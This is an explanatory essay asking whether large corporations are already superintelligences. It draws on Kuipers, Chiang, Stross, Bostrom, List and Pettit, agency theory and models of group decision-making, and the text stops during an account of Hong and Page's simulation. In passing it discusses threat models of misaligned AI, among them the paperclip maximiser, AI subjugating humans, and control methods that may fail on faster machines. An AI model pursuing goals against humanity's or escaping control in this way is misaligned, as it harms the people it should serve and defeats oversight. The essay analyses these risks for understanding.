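# Are corporations superhuman intelligences? Firms, AI systems and the limits of human brains

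## The claim that corporations are already superintelligent

A corporation, or firm, is a legally recognised organisation of people that owns property, makes contracts and acts through its staff. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking. Since the early 2010s, a number of writers have argued that large corporations already are superintelligences, or something close to them, and that a superintelligent AI would therefore be a new form of something that already exists. The argument comes up most often in debates about the risks of AI, usually as a reply to people who fear machines with goals of their own.

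In its strongest form, the argument is that large firms already fit the description of a misaligned superintelligence. A large firm gathers information about markets, laws, technologies and rivals, and uses it to make plans. It can do things that no single person can, such as design an airliner. It also pursues profit, growth or its own survival, which overlap with what people in general want but are not the same. By a misaligned superintelligence, AI researchers mean more or less a system that reasons about the world in general, outperforms individuals at many tasks and pursues goals that differ from humanity's. If General Motors fits that description, humanity has already survived alongside misaligned superintelligences for a long time.

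None of these steps is silly, which is why the claim deserves a test part by part.

### Where the claim comes from

In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) considered the risk of a robot takeover very small and wanted people to look at corporations instead. He argued that corporations fit the textbook definition of an intelligent agent, a system that takes in information and chooses actions to pursue goals. In his view, they share the planet with humans as a second kind of intelligent being and have some large advantages. They have no fixed lifespan, so they can earn compound interest over many decades, and they can split, merge with other corporations or own them outright. Kuipers feared that people would be subjugated, and compared their position to that of chickens and dairy cows, which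 are in no danger of extinction.

Yet he also wrote that a corporation has no imagination, which is an odd weakness for a superintelligence. He argued that it cannot picture a state of affairs that does not yet exist, and that individuals are far better than committees at innovative design. His example was Apple, which relied on Steve Jobs to envision its products.

The idea reached a wider public in December 2017, through two science fiction writers. Ted Chiang's BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) opens with Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends up covering the whole earth in strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it strange that a machine clever enough to solve problems beyond any human would never step back and consider whether its course of action was a good idea, a capacity he calls insight. He then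 concluded that corporations, where technologists already work, are machines without insight, and that technologists' fears about AI describe their own business methods.

Unlike looser versions of the claim, Chiang's acknowledges that corporations do not operate autonomously and that the people in charge of them presumably do have insight. He argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. As a remedy, he wants companies to question their own goals, and he complains that governments have left the internet almost entirely unregulated.

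A month later, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the resemblance between corporations and superintelligent AI is no reason to dismiss the prospect of such an AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars because the same process drives both, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. This seems right, and it applies to every version of the claim. However closely firms resemble a superintelligent AI, the resemblance is no evidence about whether such an AI is coming.

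The other science fiction writer, Charles Stross, gave the claim its best-known phrase when he called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in a talk to the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hackers' conference. He dated the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. Before that, founders needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

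Stross built his argument on the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can improve itself but cannot change its goal, so it eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. In Stross's version, every firm has an overt goal, such as selling beer or life insurance, and an underlying goal of bringing in revenue. A firm that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Firms mostly earn revenue by pursuing their overt goal, but sometimes it is easier to change their surroundings to bring in money, as car makers did when they lobbied for laws that favoured cars over buses and trams.

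Regulators are supposed to prevent this, and Stross credits legal rules with making modern cars safer. But he says regulation can fail because former insiders of an industry end up running the agency that oversees it, or because the rules come too late. He remarked that the European Union's rule on cookie notices might have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it didn't arrive until 2011, when trackers already had methods that did not need cookies.

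The word "slow" carries much of the weight here. Stross thinks that the law copes badly with corporations and would cope worse with systems that change too fast for lawmakers to follow. So the man who called corporations AIs also pointed to a large difference between the two. (He did not expect superintelligent machines either, and dismissed the whole idea of a technological singularity as a religion in disguise.)

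These texts support a weaker claim than the one people have drawn from them. Kuipers wrote about collective intelligence, Stross about slow AI, and Chiang about machines without insight. All three worried about the power of corporations and the goals they serve. The claim that a corporation thinks better than any human could needs a separate argument.

Another view is that corporations and AI are alike but neither is a mind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi class markets, bureaucracies and large language models as "social technologies". Each compresses a complex world into summaries that limited human minds can work with, such as prices or government statistics. Farrell and Shalizi see no intentions in any of these systems, and they observe that people treated bureaucracies, nations and even markets as if they were intelligent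 beings long before anyone treated computers that way. On this view, corporations and AI can both transform a society without being superintelligent.

### What people conclude from it

People who accept the claim draw at least three different conclusions from it.

Some conclude that society should curb corporations and worry less about machines. The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow argues this in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, a blog post of April 2026 that followed a public debate with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Doctorow says he is terrified of limited liability corporations, which he describes as artificial lifeforms that people built and that have slipped out of control and conquered legislatures, agencies and courts. He asks Bengio to build open, auditable public software first, to break the corporations' hold, and promises to help fight an evil machine if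 one still looms after that. In Pluralistic's *Rights for robots* (2026), he traces the trouble to the law that treats corporations as persons, and warns against making the same mistake with chatbots. In November 2026, Nick Couldry responded in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* to warnings from inside the AI companies about models running out of control. Couldry argues that Big Tech finds it harder to admit the problem of a predatory computational power driven only by the search for profit.

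The case for curbing corporations may well be good, but it depends on their being powerful and badly governed, not superintelligent. Doctorow combines it with the belief that AI is not intelligent and that current techniques will not make it so. That belief has held up less well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists what AI systems have already done, including producing a proof about the breakdown of solutions to the equations of fluid flow and moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

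Others find the comparison reassuring. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* grants that corporations are sociopaths and have done great damage, but considers them a great force for good because they compete by selling useful things and mostly obey the law. It predicts that boards will hand more and more decisions to computers, and that the result will be much like the present world, with cheaper goods and more leisure. But it says the machines will be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while", and predicts that a superintelligence at the head of a government would be far more hazardous, since governments make their own laws. Its optimism therefore depends on a legal order that is stronger than the corporation, and it is disputed whether any such order would be stronger than a superintelligent AI.

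A more practical conclusion is that centuries of dealing with corporations can teach people how to control AI. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats all three as inventions that make up for individual minds' limited ability to find patterns in large amounts of data, and finds that they pose analogous problems of control. Kuipers leans this way too when he calls for law and social pressure to make corporations behave as responsible members of society. Stross's account is harder to reconcile with this conclusion, because much of the experience he reports is of controls that fail. The lesson also applies only to the extent that corporations and AI are alike in strength, since a method that controls a slow firm may fail on a faster machine.

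### Three forms of superintelligence

People disagree partly because the word "superintelligent" covers several abilities that need not go together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three in his book *Superintelligence*, and AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, has applied them to firms.

A *speed superintelligence* is a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. A firm can do some large jobs faster than one person can. A hundred clerks, for example, will check a hundred thousand invoices much sooner than one clerk would. But AISafety.info points out that no number of employees will write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, adds that companies, governments and academic fields seem slow compared with the people in them.

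*Collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or group. Firms come closer to this than to other forms of superintelligence. AISafety.info gives the examples of one company working out all the components of a phone and another running thousands of coffee shops at the same time. Firms can do this because the work divides into many pieces that one human can handle. But no firm today qualifies, since Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups, which include firms. A phone maker can out-design any one engineer, but not all the other engineers in the world combined.

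A *quality superintelligence* is a mind at least as fast as a human one and far better at thinking. A firm can hire the best thinker it can find and provide a laboratory and assistants, and its thinking will then be about as good as that person's. Exceeding that level is harder. AISafety.info imagines ten thousand average physicists working together to invent general relativity for the first time, and judges that they would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. Nobody has run that experiment, and the example persuades mainly because it sounds right. Still, it illustrates a real difficulty. *Superintelligence 5* also notes that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by some factor would mean. Doubling a mind's speed is easy to define, but it is unclear how many average physicists would equal one Einstein, or whether any number would.

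### How high to set the bar

A firm is far better than any one person at designing an airliner. If superintelligence means outperforming every individual at some difficult task, every aircraft maker is superintelligent. But so is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), written well before the recent debate, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from creative work in science to common wisdom and dealing with others. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community, while granting that they can perform tasks that no individual can.

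Genewein and colleagues use an even stricter definition. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and name large corporations as an example of a group that big. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 30,000 experts, the ASI would have to surpass 300,000 person-years of skilled work within a year.

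Two details of the definition bear on firms. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could spend the decade building an ASI and let it solve the problem. They are also well coordinated, by which Genewein and colleagues mean the best that a group from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its most able member or through a team of the ideal size. An ASI has to beat this ideal group, and an actual corporation with 30,000 employees, many of them in sales and payroll, falls well short of it.

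On this scale, a large corporation ranks somewhere above a single person and below ASI, and is a rough benchmark that ASI must exceed. The claim that corporations are already superintelligent is therefore partly ruled out by definition. Genewein and colleagues say they chose a high bar to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, and they accept that a single ASI might itself consist of millions of running copies. They also concede that a system at the level of human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence. Whichever definition is used, it remains a factual question whether something could outperform a well-run organisation by as wide a margin as the organisation outperforms one person, and by what means.

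Genewein and colleagues think that digital systems have advantages that grow with more computing power. Computers can run faster, hold more in working memory, copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned, and pass experience between copies at high bandwidth. A firm made of people can buy better computers, but it cannot give its staff these abilities.

How much that matters depends on several questions about firms. One is whether a corporation has goals of its own or only those of the people in it. Others are how much ability it gains by pooling theirs, when adding people stops helping, and whether it can ever react faster or decide more rationally than they do. There may also be thoughts that require one large mind and that no number of smaller ones could reach by talking to each other. An organisation that could copy its best employee ten thousand times might work quite differently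 from any company so far. Another question is whether a firm can improve its own thinking and then use that improvement to make the next one, as many researchers expect AI to do.

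## Whether a corporation is an agent with goals of its own

A corporation can be a misaligned superintelligence only if it is an agent with goals that are in some sense its own. If only its shareholders, managers and staff have goals, then "General Motors wants to sell more cars" is just shorthand for what some of those people want.

Kuipers uses the textbook definition of an agent from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An agent is anything that can be regarded as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, such as hands or motors. A corporation easily meets this definition, since it learns about its surroundings from sales figures and market reports and acts on them by hiring, suing and signing contracts. Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent must also store knowledge and reason from it. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in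 databases and memos, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its staff. Some of its reasoning follows fixed business processes. In other cases, one person proposes something and others check the proposal against the company's priorities.

This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which has a sensor and a switch. It is harder to show that a firm is a separate agent from the people in it. Kuipers's evidence is that Apple dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if the two had been the same agent. But this shows only that Apple was not Jobs, since a group of managers outvoting one man would have produced the same result. Kuipers grants that the dismissal could be seen as office politics, but replies that such politics may be how a corporation makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does. He also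 treats separateness as a matter of degree, since a tiny company is practically the same agent as its founders. In his slides, he describes a corporation's intelligence as "only partly" distinct from that of the humans in it.

### Views that no member holds

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made a better case for separateness, most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on those preferences in light of how it represents things. Pettit's example of a robot that finds bottles lying on their sides and stands them up meets all three.

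A firm has reports that describe the world, targets that describe its goals, and staff who act on both. But it is hard to say how the opinions of many people become the opinion of one firm. Majority voting is the obvious method, but it can fail even when every voter is sensible.

Suppose three directors must decide whether to buy a safety device for a plant. They agree that the firm should buy it if the plant is dangerous and the device would fix the danger, and not otherwise.

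| | Is the plant dangerous? | Would the device fix such a danger? | Dangerous and fixable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Director B thinks the plant is dangerous but the device is useless. Director C thinks the device would work but the plant is safe. Each director is consistent, yet the board has declared that the plant is dangerous, that the device would fix it, and that the plant is not both dangerous and fixable. This happens because A and B form the majority on the danger, A and C form the majority on the device, and only A accepts both claims. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a paradox that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

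The board can remove the inconsistency with a premise-based procedure. The chair takes a vote on only the first two questions and deduces the answer to the third from the results, so the firm buys the device. Its position is now consistent, but two of its three directors think the purchase is a mistake.

A group's decision can even override the views of all its members. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines a company whose employee-owners are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of the three workers rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise wins by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure commits the company to making it.

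A board could instead keep its verdict on the purchase and give up one of the premises, for example by declaring the plant safe after all, but that would also override a majority. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, give all members equal weight, settle each question in the same way from the members' opinions on that question alone, and still always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

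Few boards vote on premises one at a time, but Pettit argues that the same problem arises when a group makes decisions over time. Suppose a political party votes in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. Each vote may have a majority behind it, and every member may have a budget that adds up, while the party's budget does not. Its followers would soon stop taking it seriously. To be effective, a group with a purpose must therefore usually let its past decisions bind its new ones, even where its members would now vote differently. Pettit thinks this makes the group a subject in its own right, because its judgments are consistent over time in a way that separate votes would not be.

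The argument shows that a firm can hold a position that no member holds, but not that one can understand the firm without looking at its members. Director B, who expects the premise-based procedure to lead to a useless purchase, can vote that the plant is safe. The board then finds the plant safe by two votes to one and buys nothing. B's tactical vote explains why the board's official belief is one that only Director C actually holds.

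*Accounting for groups* supports the same conclusion with evidence from a powerful international regulatory board. It examines how the board makes its judgments and argues that each of List and Pettit's conditions can fail there in ways that are easy to explain by looking at individuals. The dispute continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which sets List and Pettit's account against the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's research and asks in its subtitle whether groups really exist.

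List's more general argument does not depend on voting. He argues that if social scientists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as agents, that is a provisional reason to believe they are agents, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. He points out that economists model the firm as a rational actor, and suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the model of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. The argument therefore depends largely on whether real firms behave like that.

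### The stated goal and the actual one

Kuipers describes a for-profit corporation as having a clear and explicit goal, which is to maximise shareholder value. The law is less clear. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and in 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist for protecting the company's culture at the shareholders' expense. But courts presume that directors act in the company's interest, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. A competent lawyer can justify many decisions as good for shareholders in the long term, and Kuipers himself concludes that directors may lawfully consider employees or the environment if they can justify it this way.

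Even if the law gave a corporation a perfectly clear goal, the people carrying it out would have goals of their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and its classic treatment is *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976). A principal, such as a shareholder, engages an agent, such as a manager, to act on the principal's behalf and make some of the decisions. ("Agent" here has its older meaning of someone who acts for another.) If both look after their own interests, the manager will not always do what is best for the shareholder.

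Suppose a manager can spend $100,000 of the firm's money on a grand office that is worth $40,000 to her. If she owns the whole firm, she loses $60,000 on the office, so she won't buy it. If she owns 5% of the firm, the office costs her only $5,000, so she comes out $35,000 ahead while the other shareholders pay the rest.

Shareholders can restrain the manager with audits, budget limits and pay schemes, and Jensen and Meckling call the expense of these monitoring costs. The manager may also spend money to guarantee good behaviour, which they call bonding costs. The value still lost because the manager's decisions differ from the best ones for the shareholders is the residual loss. These three together make up the agency costs, which generally cannot be reduced to zero. Trying to do so would not be sensible, since at some point another dollar spent on auditing saves less than a dollar. A firm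 can therefore fall short of its maximum value even if nobody in it has made a mistake.

Pay schemes only partly solve the problem, because owners see only part of what managers do and can't observe good judgment directly. They instead reward something they can measure, such as this year's profit, which a manager can raise by putting off maintenance. Managers face the same difficulty with their own subordinates. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen (2025)*, the idea that motivated Jensen's work was that people pursue their own objectives, and that the resulting conflicts cause losses however the organisation is set up.

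It is hard to measure how much this matters in practice, because outsiders rarely know which projects a firm turned down or what its chief executive stood to gain. Décaire and Sosyura could see both in the oil and gas industry. For *CEO Pet Projects*, they studied more than 229,000 drilling projects at American firms under 412 chief executives, and looked up where those executives privately owned land. Starting a project within three miles of such land raises the value of the land's mineral rights by 92% on average.

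Firms were 21 percentage points more likely to start exploring in a region where the chief executive owned investment land. Wells in fields near the executive's land produced 11.5% less than similar wells of the same firm, and their estimated net present value (what a project is worth today, after costs) was 30.1% lower. This is the opposite of what we would expect if executives were buying land where they knew the oil was good. Firms were also more likely to go on exploring these fields after the first wells came up dry.

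Executives tend to buy land where their relatives live, which has little to do with a firm's drilling prospects. Décaire and Sosyura then used this pattern to retest the effect, and it remained. The effect was weaker where the chief executive owned more of the firm, as one would expect, since that executive would bear more of the cost.

This is strong evidence that managers can steer a firm towards their own ends, but it doesn't show that profit is irrelevant. Only about 22% of the executives owned such land, and a project with a lower value may still make money. Competition also limits how far a firm can stray from seeking profit, because a firm that wastes enough money eventually fails. Managers still have considerable freedom within those limits, especially since many firms settle for a profit that is good enough, which economists call satisficing.

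Jensen and Meckling argued that a firm is a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts between people whose conflicting aims settle into some kind of balance. In their view it behaves like a market, and nobody thinks the wheat market has goals. They also complained that the standard "theory of the firm" was really a theory of markets that treated the firm as a black box. This weakens List's appeal to economics, since the economists who looked inside the firm thought it a mistake to treat it as a person with intentions.

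The comparison with the wheat market goes too far. Unlike the market, a firm has a board that can adopt a plan, managers whose job is to carry it out, and past commitments that it must mostly honour. A firm's behaviour does come out of a struggle between its parts, but the same may be true of a brain, so this doesn't settle whether a firm is an agent with its own goals.

### Whether an agent has to be consistent

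A stricter test, from decision theory, is whether a corporation maximises expected utility. An agent does this if it gives every possible outcome a value, weights each value by its probability, and always chooses the action with the highest average. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains the usual argument for this standard, that if someone's preferences do not fit it, others can manipulate them into giving up things they value for no gain.

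*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities (2017)* illustrates this with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person will pay a penny to swap mushrooms for pineapple, then swap pineapple for onions and onions for mushrooms at no charge, and end up with the original pizza and one penny less.

Few people have tastes like that, but a board of quite ordinary directors can. Suppose that three directors rank three sites for a factory:

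| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Leeds | Lyon | Turin |
| Director B | Lyon | Turin | Leeds |
| Director C | Turin | Leeds | Lyon |

Board members A and B prefer Lyon to Turin, A and C prefer Leeds to Lyon, and B and C prefer Turin to Leeds. If the firm has reserved the Turin site and each change costs $10,000 in fees, the board will vote to move to Lyon, then to Leeds, then back to Turin, and the firm will have spent $30,000 to end up with the site it started with.

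Spending can also be inconsistent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives another example, in which a hospital administrator can pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people. A hospital that buys the transplant and refuses the machine could have saved more lives for less money. An administrator who avoids all such waste will behave as if every life had the same price, even if he has no price in mind. In a large organisation, where each department has its own budget, such inconsistencies arise easily and are hard to notice.

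The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that firms do not meet the conditions under which an agent must act as if it were maximising one consistent quantity. The people in a firm have different aims, and an executive may pass up a gain for the company for fear of personal legal trouble. Corporations sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, and sometimes as if their executives were lazy in the face of competition. He therefore refers to a corporation's "pseudo-goals".

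The example of the oil executives supports his claim. But Yudkowsky adds that the humans inside corporations do not meet the conditions either. If agency required perfect consistency, no human would be an agent, and the word would be of little use. Yudkowsky does not draw that conclusion himself, but he grants that corporations can often plan by weighing consequences, because their members can.

It is also doubtful that the test can separate agents from other things. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept (2019)* broadly defends an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour can be read as maximising some utility function. The board that goes round in circles is consistent if it likes going round in circles. We can call it inconsistent only after deciding what a board might sensibly want.

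*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the other half of the argument, that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility must be wasting something. The board can protect itself by never accepting a site it likes less than one it has already turned down. After moving from Turin to Lyon and then to Leeds, it will refuse to go back to Turin. It still has no overall ranking of the three cities, and where it ends up depends on the order of the offers, but nobody can use up its money by offering it one move after another.

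So inconsistency does not disqualify firms as agents. Firms and people still differ in how inconsistent they are, but the source of the inconsistency seems more important to me.

People are inconsistent mostly because they forget, get tired or change their minds. The people in a firm, unlike the parts of a brain, have their own money and careers, so some of them profit from the firm's inconsistencies and will defend them.

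Pettit concedes that a group is an unusual subject in other ways. It has no perception or memory apart from its members'. Its beliefs and aims are all-or-nothing, without the degrees of confidence needed to calculate expected utility, and they usually cover only matters related to its purpose. The all-or-nothing claim may be too strong, since many firms put probabilities into their forecasts, but he is right that a group's beliefs and aims are usually narrow.

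### How far the word fits

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more practical test: something counts as an agent if treating it as one lets people usefully predict its behaviour in many situations. List accepts this as good evidence of agency, but not as its definition. Large firms do fairly well on the test. If the price of oil doubles, people can predict that oil companies will drill more without knowing who sits on their boards. Treating a company as an agent is less helpful for predicting which of two similar fields it will drill first, because that may depend on personal interests, such as where the chief executive owns land.

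A large, lasting firm can therefore be called an agent if its procedures make its decisions bind later ones. Calling a one-person company an agent adds little, because the owner's goals explain everything it does. A large firm's goals are real but not fixed. Law and competition keep them somewhere near profit, and the people inside the firm shift them within that range. Arbital notes that firms seldom act in a unified way against the personal interests of everyone in them, which is one way they differ from the paperclip maximiser.

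Calling a corporation an agent has practical consequences in law. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap, for instance through penalties on its assets or its licence to operate. The fault lay in how the company organised its work, and a penalty on the company gives its owners a reason to reorganise it, even though Jensen and Meckling would object that a legal fiction cannot be responsible for anything.

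List even calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence, running on social instead of electronic hardware, and the description would fit a team of AI systems equally well. It doesn't imply that such an agent is clever, since the robot that stands bottles upright is also an agent.

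## How groups combine human ability, and where the gains run out

A firm's intelligence has to come from its staff and the tools they use, which now include AI. But the claim that corporations were superhuman long before AI depends on what an organisation can achieve by combining ordinary human minds. It can give each person a different part of a job, have many people attempt the same job and keep the best result, or have them vote or average their estimates.

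### Dividing the work

Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, and SpaceX a far better rocket, because the work splits into parts. One engineer understands engines, another aerodynamics, a third structures and a fourth the electronics that steer the rocket, and each does the part they do best.

Suppose that each of the four would score 95 out of 100 in their own field and 40 in the other three. If any one of them designed the rocket alone, it would have one good part and three bad ones, and a rocket with a bad engine doesn't fly, however good its electronics are. Together they score 95 on every part. No human is that good at all four, so the team is superhumanly broad. But no part of the rocket is better than its specialist could make it, and hiring a second aerodynamicist who also scores 95 won't produce an aerodynamic design that scores 99.

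This is slightly too strict, because specialisation also makes the specialists better. Someone who has worked on turbine blades for thirty years knows things about them that a generalist never will. A firm can then split the field again, into blade cooling and blade alloys, and gain a little more. But each split adds people who have to understand each other, and no specialist can get better at a narrow subject than one human career allows.

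Some tasks can't be divided among people. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, before computers had mastered the game. The company can't assign one employee to the left side of the board and another to the right, because a stone on one side changes the value of the stones on the other. It can have its strongest player play, but Arbital expects that it would not do much better than that player could alone, and so would lose to the world champion. If it hired the world champion, it would play at about the champion's level.

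### Keeping the best of many ideas

Coming up with a good idea is also hard to divide into parts, but many people can try at once. A firm can ask everybody for a suggestion and use only the best one.

A toy model shows how much this helps. Suppose that the quality of a person's idea follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Most ideas then fall between 80 and 120, and about one in forty is better than 140. If *n* people each have one idea, independently of each other, the best of them will on average have a quality of

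100 + 20*e*(*n*),

where *e*(*n*) is the average size of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people *e*(*n*) is 0.56, for a hundred it is 2.51 and for a thousand 3.24.

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

(One popular presentation of this model gives lower averages, such as 125 for a hundred people, but those would need a standard deviation of about 10, not 20.)

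The first nine extra people add 31 points, the next ninety add 19, and the next nine hundred add 15. For large groups, *e*(*n*) grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of *n*, so a firm has to keep multiplying its staff to get similar gains.

A team of a thousand is still superhuman in one sense, because one person working alone would have an idea as good as the team's average choice only about once in 1,700 attempts. But every idea the team considers comes from one of its members, so a single person can have an idea that good.

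The bell curve is an assumption, and it favours the conclusion that large groups are disappointing. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, as may be true of inventions, the distribution of quality has a heavy tail, and searching through more people improves the best idea much more. Under one common heavy-tailed distribution, quadrupling the number of people makes the best idea roughly twice as good. Nobody has a unit for the quality of ideas, so it is hard to say which distribution is right. The model is more useful for showing what can go wrong, and two of its assumptions clearly make firms look better than they are.

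One assumption is that people's ideas are independent. Colleagues have often studied the same subjects and read the same reports, and if the whole industry has a blind spot, they probably all share it. Suppose half of the variation in quality comes from things everyone in the firm has in common. Asking more people then helps only with the other half. The formula becomes 100 + 20√(1 − *ρ*)*e*(*n*), where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two people's ideas, here 0.5. The best of a thousand ideas now averages 146 instead of 165. A group of fewer than sixty people with independent ideas could match that.

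The other assumption is that the firm can recognize the best idea. Suppose instead that a manager rates each idea with random errors that vary as much as the ideas do (both have a standard deviation of 20). The manager will often choose an overrated idea over a better one. With a thousand independent ideas, the chosen one again averages about 146. If the ideas are also correlated as before, it averages about 126, and six or seven people with independent ideas and a perfect judge would do as well as the thousand.

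### The move nobody would have chosen

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. In the second game, its 37th move looked like a mistake to a professional commentator, who said that humans never play it because it is bad. The move more or less won the game. AlphaGo's developers later said the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about one in ten thousand.

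A company with tens of thousands of Go players might therefore have received the suggestion, but its senior players would have turned it down. So even a firm whose staff produce brilliant ideas can use only those its decision-makers recognise as good, which limits its creative and strategic intelligence to something near theirs.

Judging a solution is usually easier than finding one, but it can still be hard. Anyone can tell that a rocket needs more work after it explodes. Finding the flaw in the blueprints, before anyone pays to build the rocket, takes much the same skills as designing one that works.

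A company can get around this limit by testing ideas instead of judging them. An online shop can show half its customers one version of a page and half another, and keep whichever sells more, even if no one in the company understands why. A drug company can screen thousands of compounds without a theory of which will work. With enough practice games, the Go company might have discovered that its players were wrong about move 37. So the limit matters most when trials are expensive or results are slow. It hardly matters when choosing the colour of a button, but a board considering a merger can't try it a thousand times and has to rely on its own judgment.

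### Voting and averaging

When a question has a right answer, a group can do better than its members without anyone having to know which member is best. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out why in 1785. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than each voter.

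If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that this figure approaches 100% as the group grows, so mediocre judges could together make a superhuman one if each is right more often than not. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. On a question that misleads most people, a large vote is therefore worse than asking one of them.

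Independence matters even more here than it did for ideas. Suppose all 101 voters rely on one briefing paper, which misleads them all on one question in five. The majority will then be wrong on at least a fifth of the questions, and adding more voters who have read the same paper will not help.

Averages behave in a similar way. Suppose that several managers estimate next year's sales, and that each manager's error has a standard deviation *σ* (sigma) of $20 million. If any two managers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

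*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

As more managers join, the second term in the brackets shrinks because their individual errors cancel out, but the first term stays the same because it represents the error they share. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in the average, in millions of dollars.

| Managers | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
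| 4 | 10 | 13.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.25 between managers' errors makes ten thousand managers no better than four independent ones. The firm gets nearly all of the possible gain from the first twenty-five people it asks.

Averaging also works for fewer problems than the other methods. It can improve a sales forecast, but averaging two rocket designs would probably not produce a working rocket.

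### Whether diversity can replace ability

If shared errors are the problem, a firm might do better to hire people who think differently from one another than the cleverest people. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

They simulated problem solvers looking for the highest point on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Each solver is defined by three step lengths, for example 2, 5 and 9. It checks the point two ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then tries five ahead, then nine, and starts again. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher point. Solvers in a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher point.

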